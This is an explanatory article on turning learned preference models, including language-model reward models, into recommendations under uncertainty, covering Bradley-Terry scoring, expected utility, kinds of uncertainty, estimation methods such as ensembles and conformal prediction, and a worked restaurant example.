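# Using uncertainty in learned preference models to decide what to recommend

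## From a model of preferences to a recommendation

A recommender system picks one or a few options from more than a person could inspect. Streaming services do this with films, medical decision aids with treatments, and developers of language models with candidate answers to a question. Each relies on a preference model, which is trained on people's choices or ratings to predict how much a person would value an option. These predictions are rarely equally good. A model trained on thousands of reactions to crime dramas and a dozen to silent films will score both, but its scores for silent films deserve less trust.

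Stanford's textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) covers inferring what people value and acting on that inference in separate chapters. Uncertainty makes it hard to go from inference to action. A system can present the option with the best average prediction, choose a safer one, ask the person a question first, or recommend nothing. The sensible choice depends on how the predictions could be wrong and how bad an error would be.

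### Learning from comparisons

A wine taster may struggle to rank thirty bottles but can usually say which of two glasses is better. Much preference data therefore consists of pairwise comparisons, including the data used to train reward models, which are preference models that score a language model's responses. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training with human feedback, Lambert reports that almost everyone in that field trains on pairwise rankings and keeps ratings as supplementary data.

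The usual tool for turning comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. It gives each option a score r and sets the probability that a person chooses a over b at

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

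Fitting the model means inferring the scores from people's choices. Suppose people choose a over b in 73 of 100 comparisons. The score gap that best fits these choices is ln(73/27), or about 1. If they also choose b over c in 73 of 100, then a scores about 2 above c, and the model predicts that 88% would choose a over c, although nobody has compared the two. A language model has too many possible responses to list, so developers train a neural network to compute r from the prompt and the response. Training lowers the average of −ln P(chosen over rejected). When a scores 1 above b, this term is 0.31 if someone chooses a and 1.31 if they choose b, so surprising choices move the scores most.

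*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes one interpretation of why choices would follow this curve. At every comparison, the person perceives each option's fixed value plus fresh random noise, and picks the option whose perceived value is higher. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the result is exactly the formula above. Normal noise gives a closely related formula that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927.

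Bradley-Terry gives each option one score, which puts the options in a single order, so it cannot represent circular preferences like those in rock-paper-scissors. With ten options, it has only nine free numbers to fit 45 pairwise probabilities. Its predictions also depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same predictions as 102 and 101. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a reward score alone is not a probability that a response is correct. Anyone who wants to use the score as a confidence has to convert it to a probability first, then check its calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted thing happens.

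### Utility and expected utility

Bradley-Terry scores measure how reliably people pick one option over another, not how much better off it leaves them. If people are offered ten pounds or nine, nearly all of them take the ten, so the fitted gap is large even though the benefit is only one pound. Comparisons alone usually determine neither the zero point nor the unit of the scale, according to the glossary of the Stanford textbook. A recommender that has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss needs a scale on which differences measure how much better or worse off people would be.

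Utility is meant to be that scale. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) reviews a weak sense of utility, in which a utility function is any assignment of numbers that puts preferred options higher, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 describe the same ranking. Choices between gambles determine the spacing between the numbers. If two reference outcomes are assigned utilities of 0 and 100, and a person finds dinner at a certain restaurant exactly as good as a 70% chance of the better outcome and a 30% chance of the worse one, the dinner has a utility of 70.

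John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions. The person can compare any two gambles, never prefers in a circle, does not reverse a clear preference over a tiny enough change in the odds, and does not reverse it when the same third possibility enters both gambles. Such a person always chooses the gamble with the higher expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the possible utilities:

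EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

An even chance of 50 or 100 has an expected utility of 75.

Lambert objects that essentially none of the four conditions hold for the data behind reward models. People's preferences drift while they label, depend on how the question is presented, can form cycles when the material is complex, and reduce many qualities to one number. This seems to describe the data correctly. A designer can still use expected utility as a standard for the recommender's own choices, but the utilities are estimates of something less stable than a person's height.

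The probabilities need not be objective either. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) recalls Leonard Savage's result that an agent whose preferences meet his rationality postulates behaves as if maximising expected utility under its own beliefs. Those beliefs can be consistent without being accurate, so a recommender can correctly maximise expected utility using probabilities that bear little relation to what people go on to enjoy.

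### From a single score to a spread

A single score doesn't show how uncertain it is. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, uses a score with an upper and a lower bound. With the earlier scores of 2 and 1, the best single prediction is that a person chooses option a with 73% probability. If each score could be off by 0.1, the gap is between 0.8 and 1.2, and the probability is between 69% and 77%. If each could be off by 0.5, the gap is between 0 and 2, and the probability is between 50% and 88%.

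A predictive distribution is more detailed than a pair of bounds because it gives a probability to every range of values an option could have. The chance that one option beats another is then the chance that a draw from its distribution exceeds a draw from the other's. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) builds reward models this way and shows that Bradley-Terry is a special case under particular assumptions about the distributions.

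Suppose a preference model has produced a predictive distribution, in satisfaction points, for each of three restaurants. All three distributions are normal. They are also independent, so learning one restaurant's true value would not change the prediction for another.

| Option | Mean | Standard deviation | Middle 95% of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 5 | 60 to 80 |
| B | 75 | 25 | 26 to 124 |
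| C | 60 | 2 | 56 to 64 |

A resembles places the person already likes. B is new to the model's data, or its customers disagree about it. C is a canteen where every meal is much the same. The scale uses 100 as a reference point, and scores can go above it.

### Too little data, or people who differ

B's standard deviation of 25 could have different causes. Perhaps only a few people have eaten there, and nearly everyone would rate it alike once they had. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and which more data would reduce. Or perhaps thousands have eaten there, and half value it at 100 and half at 50. The mean is still 75 and the standard deviation still 25, but the distribution has two spikes instead of a bell shape. This is disagreement, which would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind, because people, moods or aims differ. Machine learning papers,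 including the widely used survey by Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, usually classify disagreement as a form of aleatoric uncertainty.

Most real cases mix the two, and it is the variances (the squared standard deviations) that add up:

total variance = variance of the average across plausible models + average variance within each model

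If plausible models' estimates of B's average differ with a standard deviation of 20, and individual diners vary around each average with a standard deviation of 15, the total standard deviation is √(400 + 225) = 25. More reviews can reduce the 20, but the 15 will remain until the model has information that distinguishes one diner from another.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects people's feedback but is not given to the model. This can include who the person is, what day it is, or whether raters were told to reward helpfulness or harmlessness. The paper gives the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training on their feedback teaches the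 chatbot to mention it less. This benefits most customers slightly but greatly harms the students who depend on the grant.

A single Bradley-Terry score can hide a split like this. If half the population favours a over b by a score gap of 2 and the other half favours b by the same gap, the two groups choose a with probabilities of 88% and 12%, which average to 50%. A model fitted to the pooled data then gives a and b equal scores, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. The standard set-up assumes there is no such split. As *RewardUQ* explains, it attributes all randomness in the labels to noise in choosing and treats the reward as one fixed function, so the only uncertainty left in the reward is epistemic. Some reward models instead let the reward vary at random around its mean, which pulls predicted choice probabilities towards 50%.

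Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, uses a small construction to test how firm the line is between the two kinds of uncertainty. A hidden coin toss determines the answer in one situation, but all the training data come from another, where the coin has no influence. No amount of that data shifts the odds from fifty-fifty, yet a single observation from the first situation reveals the answer. Lunch orders might leave a model just as ignorant of what someone wants on a Saturday night. Uncertainty due to disagreement between people can also be easy to reduce. If the people who dislike B are the ones who cannot stand chilli, asking the diner about chilli removes most of the uncertainty.

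Researchers disagree about what such cases show. *Position* (2025), on uncertainty in language model agents, argues that which uncertainty counts as irreducible depends on the chosen definition and class of models. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes replacing the aleatoric-epistemic division with measures based on the decision at stake and its losses. Alamri and colleagues cite others who defend the division and attribute its apparent failures to particular mathematical frameworks. A recommender can work without settling this dispute, because what it has to identify is which information it could still obtain before the choice, and from whom. The two labels are a decent first guide to that.

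### Which option to present

B has the highest average, with 75 points against 70 for A and 60 for C, so we would recommend B if we considered only averages. But there is about a 42% chance that A is the better meal. The difference A − B is normal, with a mean of 70 − 75 = −5 and a variance of 5² + 25² = 650, so its standard deviation is about 25.5. A is better than B when this difference is above zero, and zero is 5/25.5 = 0.196 standard deviations above the mean. Even C has about a 27% chance of being better than B.

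Either choice could also be wrong by a wide margin. B has a 16% chance of turning out more than 20 points worse than A and a 28% chance of turning out more than 20 points better.

Regret is the utility of the best available option minus the utility of the recommended one, calculated after the fact. If we treat the points as utilities, and A would have been worth 71, B 52 and C 60, then recommending B has a regret of 19 and recommending A has none. If B would have been worth 95 instead, recommending A has a regret of 24. The recommender has to choose before the true utilities are known.

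Which option the system should present depends on what the points measure. The same three distributions could describe dinners or treatments for a chronic illness, and a result of 40 would mean a bad evening in one case and a bad year in the other. If the points are utilities, meaning that they match the person's choices between gambles, they already include that difference, and the averages in the table are expected utilities. If they only record satisfaction, someone still has to decide how the harm of falling from 70 to 40 compares with the benefit of rising from 70 to 100. Preference models seldom supply that judgement, because choices between pairs of certain outcomes do not reveal it.

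The choice also depends on how often the situation recurs. With a one-off recommendation, the person gets a single draw from B. Over many recommendations, good and bad draws can offset each other if the errors are independent, which is part of the case for choosing by the average. The errors are not independent if B's spread comes from ignorance of one shared fact, such as whether the kitchen is bad, because a bad kitchen would spoil every visit. But repetition also brings feedback. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026), which studies learning from pairwise feedback over many rounds, judges a method by its cumulative regret, the sum of its shortfalls from the best policy. If B is truly worth 50 and A 70, a system that recommends B ten times loses 200 points in total, while one that switches to A after the first visit loses 20.

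The risk of a recommendation also depends on whether the person can refuse it. A diner who reads B's menu and finds nothing to eat can leave and go to A, losing only some time. If an assistant books and pays for the table on the diner's behalf, the diner loses that protection and bears the full risk of a bad outcome at B. How much protection refusal offers depends on what people can see beforehand. A menu reveals a good deal, a film's title reveals very little, and a patient may discover a drug's side effects only after taking it. Refusals also give the preference model another comparison to learn from, because someone who turns B down expects something else to be better. An assistant that acts alone has to wait for the outcome to get feedback.

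## How a preference model's uncertainty is estimated and tested

The example gave the three restaurants standard deviations of 5, 25 and 2 points. In practice, standard deviations have to be estimated, and different methods can give very different estimates for the same option. Some methods measure only epistemic uncertainty, and some measure only disagreement. Several perform worst on the options the recommender has the least data about.

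### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. In preference learning, the function assigns a utility to every option. Given a description of each option, such as its price and cuisine, and a list of comparisons, the model produces a mean and a variance for the utility of any option, including one that nobody has compared.

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, set out the original version. Before any choices come in, every option has an unknown utility with a mean of zero, and similar options have similar utilities. A formula called a kernel defines "similar". For options with features x and x′, a common choice sets the covariance of their utilities to

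K(x, x′) = exp(−(κ/2) × squared distance between x and x′)

Identical options have a covariance of 1. Options far apart have a covariance near 0, so a choice involving one gives almost no information about the other. The number κ controls how quickly covariance falls with distance.

The comparisons then update these beliefs. The method assumes Thurstone's model of choice, with normal noise. There is no simple formula for the updated distribution, so Chu and Ghahramani find the most probable set of utilities and fit a normal distribution around that peak. This is the Laplace approximation. A sharp peak gives small variances and a flat one gives large variances. For a new option,

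mean = kᵀ Σ⁻¹ f

variance = K(x, x) − kᵀ (Σ + Λ⁻¹)⁻¹ k

f contains the most probable utilities of the options already compared, Σ contains their covariances with each other, and k contains their covariances with the new option's utility. Λ measures how much information the comparisons provide. If the new option resembles nothing in the data, k is close to zero, so the mean approaches zero and the variance approaches its starting value of 1, as they should for an unfamiliar option.

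Uncertainty about utilities also changes the predicted choice:

P(r over s) = Φ((mean of r − mean of s) / √(2σ² + var r + var s − 2 cov(r, s)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 2σ² is the variance of the noise in the person's choices. Suppose r's mean utility is 1 higher than s's and 2σ² is 1. With no uncertainty about the utilities, the person chooses r with 84% probability. If each utility has a variance of 1.5 and the two are uncorrelated, the probability drops to 69%. But if r and s are both Ethiopian restaurants and the only uncertainty is whether this person likes Ethiopian food, the covariance is also 1.5, so the uncertainty cancels out and the probability is 84% again.

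The main practical drawback is computing time, which grows with the cube of the number of options, so twice as many options take eight times as long. Benavoli describes approximations that summarise the data with a smaller set of points, so that computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of options. Someone also has to choose features and a kernel that put similar options close together. This is manageable for restaurants but hard for paragraphs of text, which is one reason reward models usually start from a language model instead.

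### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task from different random starting points, or on different samples of the data. Each model scores an option. The average score is the prediction, and the standard deviation of the scores is the uncertainty estimate.

Suppose five members score restaurant B at 47, 71, 75, 79 and 103. The mean is 75 and the standard deviation is 20, which matches the epistemic part of B's spread in the earlier breakdown. The scores don't capture the other part, the standard deviation of 15 among diners, because each member predicts the value to an average diner. All five members can therefore give the same score to a restaurant that half its customers hate.

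Ensembles of large models take up a lot of memory. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses ten reward models built on Gemma, a small Google language model. Ten separate copies take up about 90 gigabytes, while ten small output layers on one shared copy take up about 9. With a shared copy, though, any mistake in it affects all ten reward models.

Score drift can also make an ensemble's uncertainty estimate misleading. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so each member can settle on a different one. Three members might score two answers at 2 and 1, 12 and 11, and −8 and −9. The standard deviation for each answer is 10, even though every member scores the first answer exactly 1 higher than the second. The remedy is a training penalty that keeps scores centred on zero, which *RewardUQ* calls crucial and often overlooked. Another check is to measure how much the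 difference between two answers' scores varies across members, as *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* does.

Dropout gets a similar spread of scores from a single network. It switches off a random selection of the network's internal units at each training step. If the developer leaves it on after training and scores the same option 20 times, the 20 results differ, and their mean and standard deviation are used as in an ensemble. The spread is again meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, but its size depends partly on the share of units switched off, which the developer chooses.

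### Laplace and mean-variance reward models

The Laplace approximation also works for reward models if it covers only the last layer. A fixed language model turns each response into a list of numbers z, called an embedding, and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. Training finds the best weights. The approximation then measures how far the weights could move before they fitted the comparisons noticeably worse. The uncertainty of a score is

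u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

*RewardUQ* tests a simplified version in which the matrix H starts with a small constant λ on its diagonal. Every comparison then increases H in the directions in which the two options differ.

For example, a model might have two features, spiciness and price, with λ set to 1. If it learns from 99 comparisons, each between dishes that differ by one unit of spiciness and cost the same, H is 100 for spiciness and 1 for price. A dish with a spiciness of 1 and a price of 0 then has an uncertainty of 0.1, while a dish with a spiciness of 0 and a price of 1 has an uncertainty of 1. More comparisons of this kind would not reduce the uncertainty about price. This is epistemic uncertainty about the weights only, because the method takes the embedding as given.

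A mean-variance model outputs a mean and a variance for each option. When similar options receive conflicting labels, training pushes the variance up, so the variance captures disagreement and noise in the labels. For restaurant B, the model would ideally give a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 15. But both outputs are single estimates, and they don't show whether they are based on ten reviews or ten thousand. An ensemble of mean-variance models can estimate both parts of B's spread, the disagreement and noise in the labels and the uncertainty from limited data.

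### Close scores and uncertain scores

Some reward modelling methods use the gap between two scores as their measure of uncertainty. The gap measures something else.

| Scores | Possible error in each score | Predicted chance of choosing the first | Range of that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.01 | 52% | 52% to 53% |
| 4 and 1 | 2 | 95% | 27% to 99.9% |

In the top row, the model's score estimates have little uncertainty and people choose almost evenly between the two options, so more comparisons would change little. In the bottom row, the model predicts a strong preference, but the true preference could be the opposite. A system that asked the user a question only when the gap between scores was small would ask in the top row, where a mistake would do no harm, and would miss the risk in the bottom row.

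### Testing the estimates

Tests of a preference model's uncertainty compare its predictions with what people later chose, because nobody can observe the true uncertainty of a prediction. The most common measure is expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group predictions by their predicted probability, find the gap between each group's average probability and the share of its predictions that came true, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at about 70%, of which 66 come true, and another 100 at about 90%, of which 80 come true. The gaps are 4 and 10 points, so the error is 7 points, or 0.07.

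A low calibration error is necessary, but it doesn't show that a model's individual predictions are accurate. A model that calls every comparison fifty-fifty has zero calibration error if the test counts each pair in both orders, as *RewardUQ* does. A model can also be right on average across a group of comparisons but wrong about each one. For example, if it predicts 80% for a hundred comparisons, and the true chance is 95% for half of them and 65% for the rest, its calibration is perfect.

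Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained ensembles on human comparisons of text summaries and found that the averaged predictions were well calibrated. To test epistemic uncertainty separately, they needed known choice probabilities, so they trained one model on all the human data, treated its predictions as the truth, and trained ensembles on choices sampled from it. The ensemble's error should have been larger where its members disagreed more, but the rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36 (1 would be a perfect match). Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained language model.

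Other tests check the upper and lower bounds on the choice probability, which *RewardUQ* derives from each score plus or minus a multiple of its uncertainty. Its bound calibration error counts only how far the observed frequency falls outside the bounds. If the lower bound is 70% and the event happens 65% of the time, the error is 5 points, but if the lower bound is 60%, the error is zero. Bounds of 0% and 100% would always pass, so the test needs to be paired with a measure that favours narrow intervals.

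*RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident when the intervals for the two options' scores do not overlap. A confident prediction is false if the person chose the option with the lower score. These errors are the most damaging for a recommender because the uncertainty estimate does not flag them.

With intervals of one standard deviation either side of the score, restaurant A covers 65 to 75 and C covers 58 to 62. These ranges do not overlap, so the preference for A over C counts as confident. B covers 50 to 100 and overlaps with both. With two standard deviations, A and C overlap as well, even though A has a 97% chance of being better. The overlap test is strict because it allows for both scores being wrong in the least favourable direction at once. The rate of confident errors therefore depends heavily on the number of standard deviations used, and two systems can be compared on that rate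 only if the number is set sensibly for each.

### What the reward model comparisons found

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, tested four designs: an ensemble of 20 small output networks on a fixed language model, an ensemble of eight lightly retrained copies, dropout with 20 passes, and a Laplace approximation on the last layer. The researchers trained them on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and evaluated them on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. The underlying language models were Qwen models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, some general-purpose and some already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons.

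The ranking rewarded confident correct predictions and penalized confident false ones. The Laplace approximation ranked first in most settings but below the ensemble of output networks on one of the three training sets. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered more than the method. The two designs that keep the language model fixed did much better when that model had already had reward training. With a general-purpose model, they did worse than the two designs that retrain the language model. This is consistent with their design, since they can't improve the embeddings that the fixed model produces.

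Larger models brought smaller and smaller gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Calibration was similar across methods, with errors typically below 0.1, though the bounds from the ensemble of output networks became much worse at 32 billion parameters with the general-purpose start. The best multiple of the standard deviation also varied. The researchers used 2 for two of the designs and 0.5 for the Laplace approximation, so standard deviations from different methods are not directly comparable. The study doesn't measure whether the estimates lead to better decisions.

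Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measured how well a model does on the cases it is most confident about, which is closer to testing a decision. Their model predicts several quantiles, such as the values that 10%, 20% and 30% of ratings should fall below. The median is the score, and the distance between quantiles shows the spread. This model is related to the mean-variance model but can also represent lopsided distributions.

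Conformal prediction then adjusts the width of the intervals using held-out examples. For each example, it counts how many neighbouring steps of the ladder an interval must span to include the actual rating. If six steps are enough for 90% of the examples, new intervals span six steps. These intervals are guaranteed to include the actual rating about 90% of the time. The guarantee doesn't assume any particular distribution, but it holds only if new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones.

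With finite data, coverage is guaranteed only on average across cases. For example, if five in six options are familiar, 98% coverage on those and 50% on the rest averages 90%. Pan and colleagues prove that coverage for individual cases also approaches the target as the data grow, provided the learned quantiles converge to the true ones.

The main test keeps the least uncertain half of all test cases. The figures are average squared errors in predicting ratings of helpfulness (HelpSteer), overall quality (UltraFeedback) and severity of harm (PKU-SafeRLHF).

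| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half, no uncertainty estimate | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Best earlier method on each dataset | 0.396 | 0.403 | 0.042 |
| Pan and colleagues | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

Even the ordinary uncertainty estimates clearly beat choosing half of the predictions at random. The new method's lead over the best earlier one is small on the first two datasets and large on the third. Each method makes its own predictions, so part of any lead could come from better predictions rather than a better choice of which to trust. The experiments concern the reward model, and Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of language models trained with it to later work.

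### Earlier results from recommender systems

Work on film and advert recommenders had already shown that the same uncertainty estimate can perform very differently on different tests. In *Estimating and Evaluating the Uncertainty of Rating Predictions and Top-n Recommendations*, Coscrato and Bridge (2023) compared nine estimators on 25 million MovieLens ratings and 100 million Netflix ratings. For 10,000 users, they held back the most recent 20% of ratings as a test.

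The first task was to identify inaccurate predictions. The ensemble's uncertainty had almost no correlation with the size of the error (0.03 on MovieLens and 0.04 on Netflix). A simple model trained to predict errors had the highest correlation on MovieLens, at 0.35. The second task was to improve a list of ten recommendations by first discarding the most uncertain 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of candidates. The error-predicting model did poorly on this task. For many estimators, discarding the films they rated most uncertain made the lists less accurate. Only two estimators improved the lists on both datasets, and one of them was a mean-variance model whose correlation with error had been below 0.1.

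This is probably because the two tasks involve different films. Correlation with error covers all the test ratings, while a list of ten contains only the films with the highest predictions, which are unusual cases. The second test is the relevant one for our purposes, and a good result on the first is weak evidence of a good result on the second. Coscrato and Bridge found no method that was best overall, and both of their datasets are about films.

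A study at Amazon got a similar result for clicks. In *Predictive Relevance Uncertainty for Recommendation Systems*, Paliwal, Majumder and Kaveri (2024) removed the least confident 10% of predictions. They measured accuracy on the rest as the chance that a clicked item scores above an unclicked one. Accuracy should rise after this removal, but on a mobile advertising dataset it fell by about 1.3 percentage points with dropout and 0.4 with an ensemble. On MovieLens, dropout raised it by 0.4 points and the ensemble barely changed it.

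The paper's explanation is that clicks are rare and the model has trouble distinguishing clicked items from unclicked ones. Dropout therefore marked the few confident click predictions as uncertain, and removing them discarded some of the model's best predictions. The paper's own method measures how far an item is from training examples that the model predicts well. It raised accuracy on both datasets, by 0.5 to 0.7 points in its best versions.

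### When the uncertainty itself is wrong

Suppose a model gives restaurant B a standard deviation of 5 when the true figure is 25. The estimated chance that B turns out more than 20 points worse than A is then about 1 in 5,000, while the true chance is 16%. An assistant that books without asking whenever the risk looks negligible would book B, and would keep doing so until the bad evenings appeared in its data.

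Overstating uncertainty is a less dramatic mistake than understating it, and easier to miss. Suppose B's true standard deviation is 5 but the model estimates it as 25. A cautious rule that subtracts one standard deviation from each mean then scores A at 65 and B at 50, and recommends A. With the correct standard deviation, B would score 70 and be recommended instead. The diner loses 5 points per dinner on average and never finds out, because they don't eat at B. Overstated uncertainty can also make an assistant ask unnecessary questions or decline to recommend anything.

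A system that only compares averages would choose B in all these cases. Errors in the uncertainty estimates matter once a rule uses them, and they matter most when they differ between options. If every standard deviation is half what it should be, a test on held-out data will show this, and doubling them all fixes it. Scaling them all by the same number doesn't help when only B's is too small, and B then looks safer than it should next to options whose standard deviations are correct.

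Unfamiliar options tend to produce this uneven kind of error. The training data place few constraints on a model's scores for them, so the members of an ensemble should disagree, but they may still agree. In Coscrato and Bridge's MovieLens results, the ensemble's uncertainty was higher for films with more ratings (a correlation of 0.59), when it should have been lower. One possible cause, which they did not test, is that each member starts with near-zero values for every film and training hardly changes them for films with few ratings, so the members agree about those films without having learned anything about them.

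Paliwal and colleagues tested whether uncertainty was higher for unfamiliar items. They left documentaries, the rarest MovieLens genre, out of the training data and measured how often a documentary received a higher uncertainty than a familiar film. Guessing would score 50%. Dropout scored 56%, the ensemble 51%, and their own method 62% at best. On shopping adverts from unfamiliar categories, the ensemble scored only 42%, so it usually gave them lower uncertainty than familiar adverts.

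Some methods estimate uncertainty by measuring how far an input is from the training data, as a Gaussian process does by design. These methods miss changes that the features don't record. If a restaurant changes its chef but the data include only cuisine and price, the measured distance between the restaurant before and after the change is zero. Embeddings can fail in the same way when a network maps very different inputs to nearly the same numbers. Paliwal and colleagues add a training penalty to discourage this.

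Conformal intervals also lose their guarantee on options unlike the training data, because the guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the held-out ones. Pan and colleagues warn that their intervals may become unreliable when a language model's responses move far from the training data. A random test split won't expose the problem, because the test options will be much like those in training. A developer who wants to know how the model behaves on new cuisines has to leave whole cuisines out of the training data and test on those.

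## When the average is enough and when it misleads

If the points in the restaurant example are utilities, B is the right recommendation, even though it can turn out far worse than A. Its standard deviation of 25 doesn't affect the choice. This follows from what utilities measure, and the proof takes a few lines.

### Why the spread drops out

A recommender can be uncertain about what will happen if the person takes an option, and also about how much the person would value each thing that could happen. Suppose an option leads to outcome x with probability p(x), and the person's utility function u gives each outcome a number. If the recommender knew u, the option's expected utility would be

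EU = p(x₁)u(x₁) + p(x₂)u(x₂) + …

In practice it has several candidate functions, each with a probability, and it averages EU across them. Every p(x) is the same under all the candidates, so only the utilities need averaging:

average EU = p(x₁)ū(x₁) + p(x₂)ū(x₂) + …

Here ū(x) is the mean utility of outcome x across the candidates, and the formula contains no variance term. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) call the result "easy (and well-known)" and use it in a system that advises on prenatal tests. In *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*, Hines (2011) calls the quantity expected expected utility because it averages once over outcomes and once over utility functions.

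For example, restaurant B might seat 60% of its guests on the terrace and 40% indoors, and the model might have two equally likely candidate functions. The first values a terrace dinner at 100 and an indoor one at 80, which makes B worth 92. The second values them at 70 and 40, which makes B worth 58. The average is 75. Swapping the indoor values gives the first function 100 and 40 and the second 70 and 80. B is then worth 76 or 74, so almost all the uncertainty about its value is gone. The average is still 75 because the mean utilities are still 85 for the terrace and 60 for indoors.

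The shortcut of using mean utilities fails if the probabilities of the outcomes depend on which candidate is right. For example, the diners who most dislike eating indoors may also tend to arrive late, when the terrace is full. The recommender then has to average the products p(x)u(x) across the candidates. This is still an average, so the spread around it still doesn't affect the recommendation.

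The average is enough even if the choice is made only once, because utilities are derived from choices between single gambles and so already reflect any reluctance to gamble. The spread of an option's possible utilities becomes relevant if the recommender can learn something before it chooses, or can choose again later, because there is more to learn about an uncertain option.

All of this assumes that expected utility is the right standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but lists risk aversion among four major challenges to it. Critics who raise this challenge think a rational person may care about the spread of utilities as well as their average, and explicitly risk-averse rules build on that idea.

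### Expected regret picks the same option

A designer might prefer to minimise regret. Averaged over the model's uncertainty, this gives the same recommendation. Hines proves the equivalence in both directions, and the reason is short:

expected regret of an option = average utility of whichever option is best − average utility of that option

The first term is the same whatever the system recommends, so the option with the highest average has the lowest expected regret. In the restaurant example, the best of the three is worth about 82.9 on average, which is more than B's 75 because B is not the best in every case. The expected regrets are therefore about 7.9 for B, 12.9 for A and 22.9 for C, and they differ by exactly as much as the means do.

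Picking the option most likely to be best is different from picking the one with the highest average. Suppose one restaurant is always worth 70, and another is worth 72 nine times in ten and 20 otherwise. The second is usually better, but its average is only 66.8. Recommending it has an expected regret of 5, against 1.8 for the first, because it is usually better by only 2 but occasionally worse by 50.

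### Adding the cost of a bad result

So far, the drop from 70 to 40 has counted the same as the rise from 70 to 100. Suppose instead that any result below 50 brings an extra loss of L points, perhaps because the dinner is an anniversary. For B, 50 is one standard deviation below the mean, and the chance of a result below it is about 16%. For A, 50 is four standard deviations below the mean, and the chance is about 3 in 100,000. The expected utilities become

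A: 70 − 0.00003L

B: 75 − 0.159L

They are equal when L is about 31.5. With a smaller loss B is better, and with a larger one A is.

| Extra loss L | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 75 | 60 |
| 20 | 70 | 71.8 | 60 |
| 31.5 | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| 50 | 70 | 67.1 | 60 |
| 100 | 70 | 59.1 | 60 |

The recommender uses the same rule in every row, with no separate penalty for uncertainty. It becomes more cautious as L rises because bad results lose more points. C, the safest of the three, is not the best choice at any realistic L. It would overtake A only at a loss of about 320,000 points, and that figure depends on the exact shape of a normal curve four standard deviations from its centre, where no preference model deserves much trust.

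This result is consistent with the proof that spread is irrelevant, because the proof is about spread in utility and the points are no longer utilities. A dinner that scores 45 points now has a utility of 45 − L. B's wide spread in points lowers its mean utility, but the better choice is still the one with the higher mean utility. With L at 20, that is still B, by 1.8 points. A designer who included that loss in the utilities and also subtracted a penalty for B's standard deviation would penalize B twice for the same bad evenings, and could switch to A for no good reason.

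When a threshold like this matters, the mean and standard deviation are not enough. The version of B that half its customers value at 100 and half at 50 has the same mean and standard deviation as the bell-shaped version. But its value never falls below 50, so no extra loss below that threshold, however large, would move the choice to A. If the threshold were 51 instead, this version would incur the extra loss half the time, and a loss of only 10 would be enough to move the choice to A.

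Errors in the standard deviation can also lead to the wrong recommendation. An ensemble that captured only the epistemic part of B's spread would give a standard deviation of 20 instead of 25. The estimated chance of a result below 50 would drop from 16% to 11%, and the break-even loss would rise from 31.5 to about 47. For someone whose true loss is 40, the system would recommend B even though A is better.

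### Finding the size of the loss

Choices between gambles can reveal L. Offer the person either a certain dinner worth 70 or a gamble on one that is usually worth 80 but has a chance q of scoring 40. If they find the two equally good, then

70 = (1 − q) × 80 + q × (40 − L)

which gives L = 10/q − 40. Someone who would accept a 25% chance of the bad dinner has no extra loss at all. For someone who would accept at most 20%, L is 10, and B remains the better recommendation. At 10%, L is 60, and A is better. So a moderate difference in the answer to one hypothetical question can change what the system should recommend.

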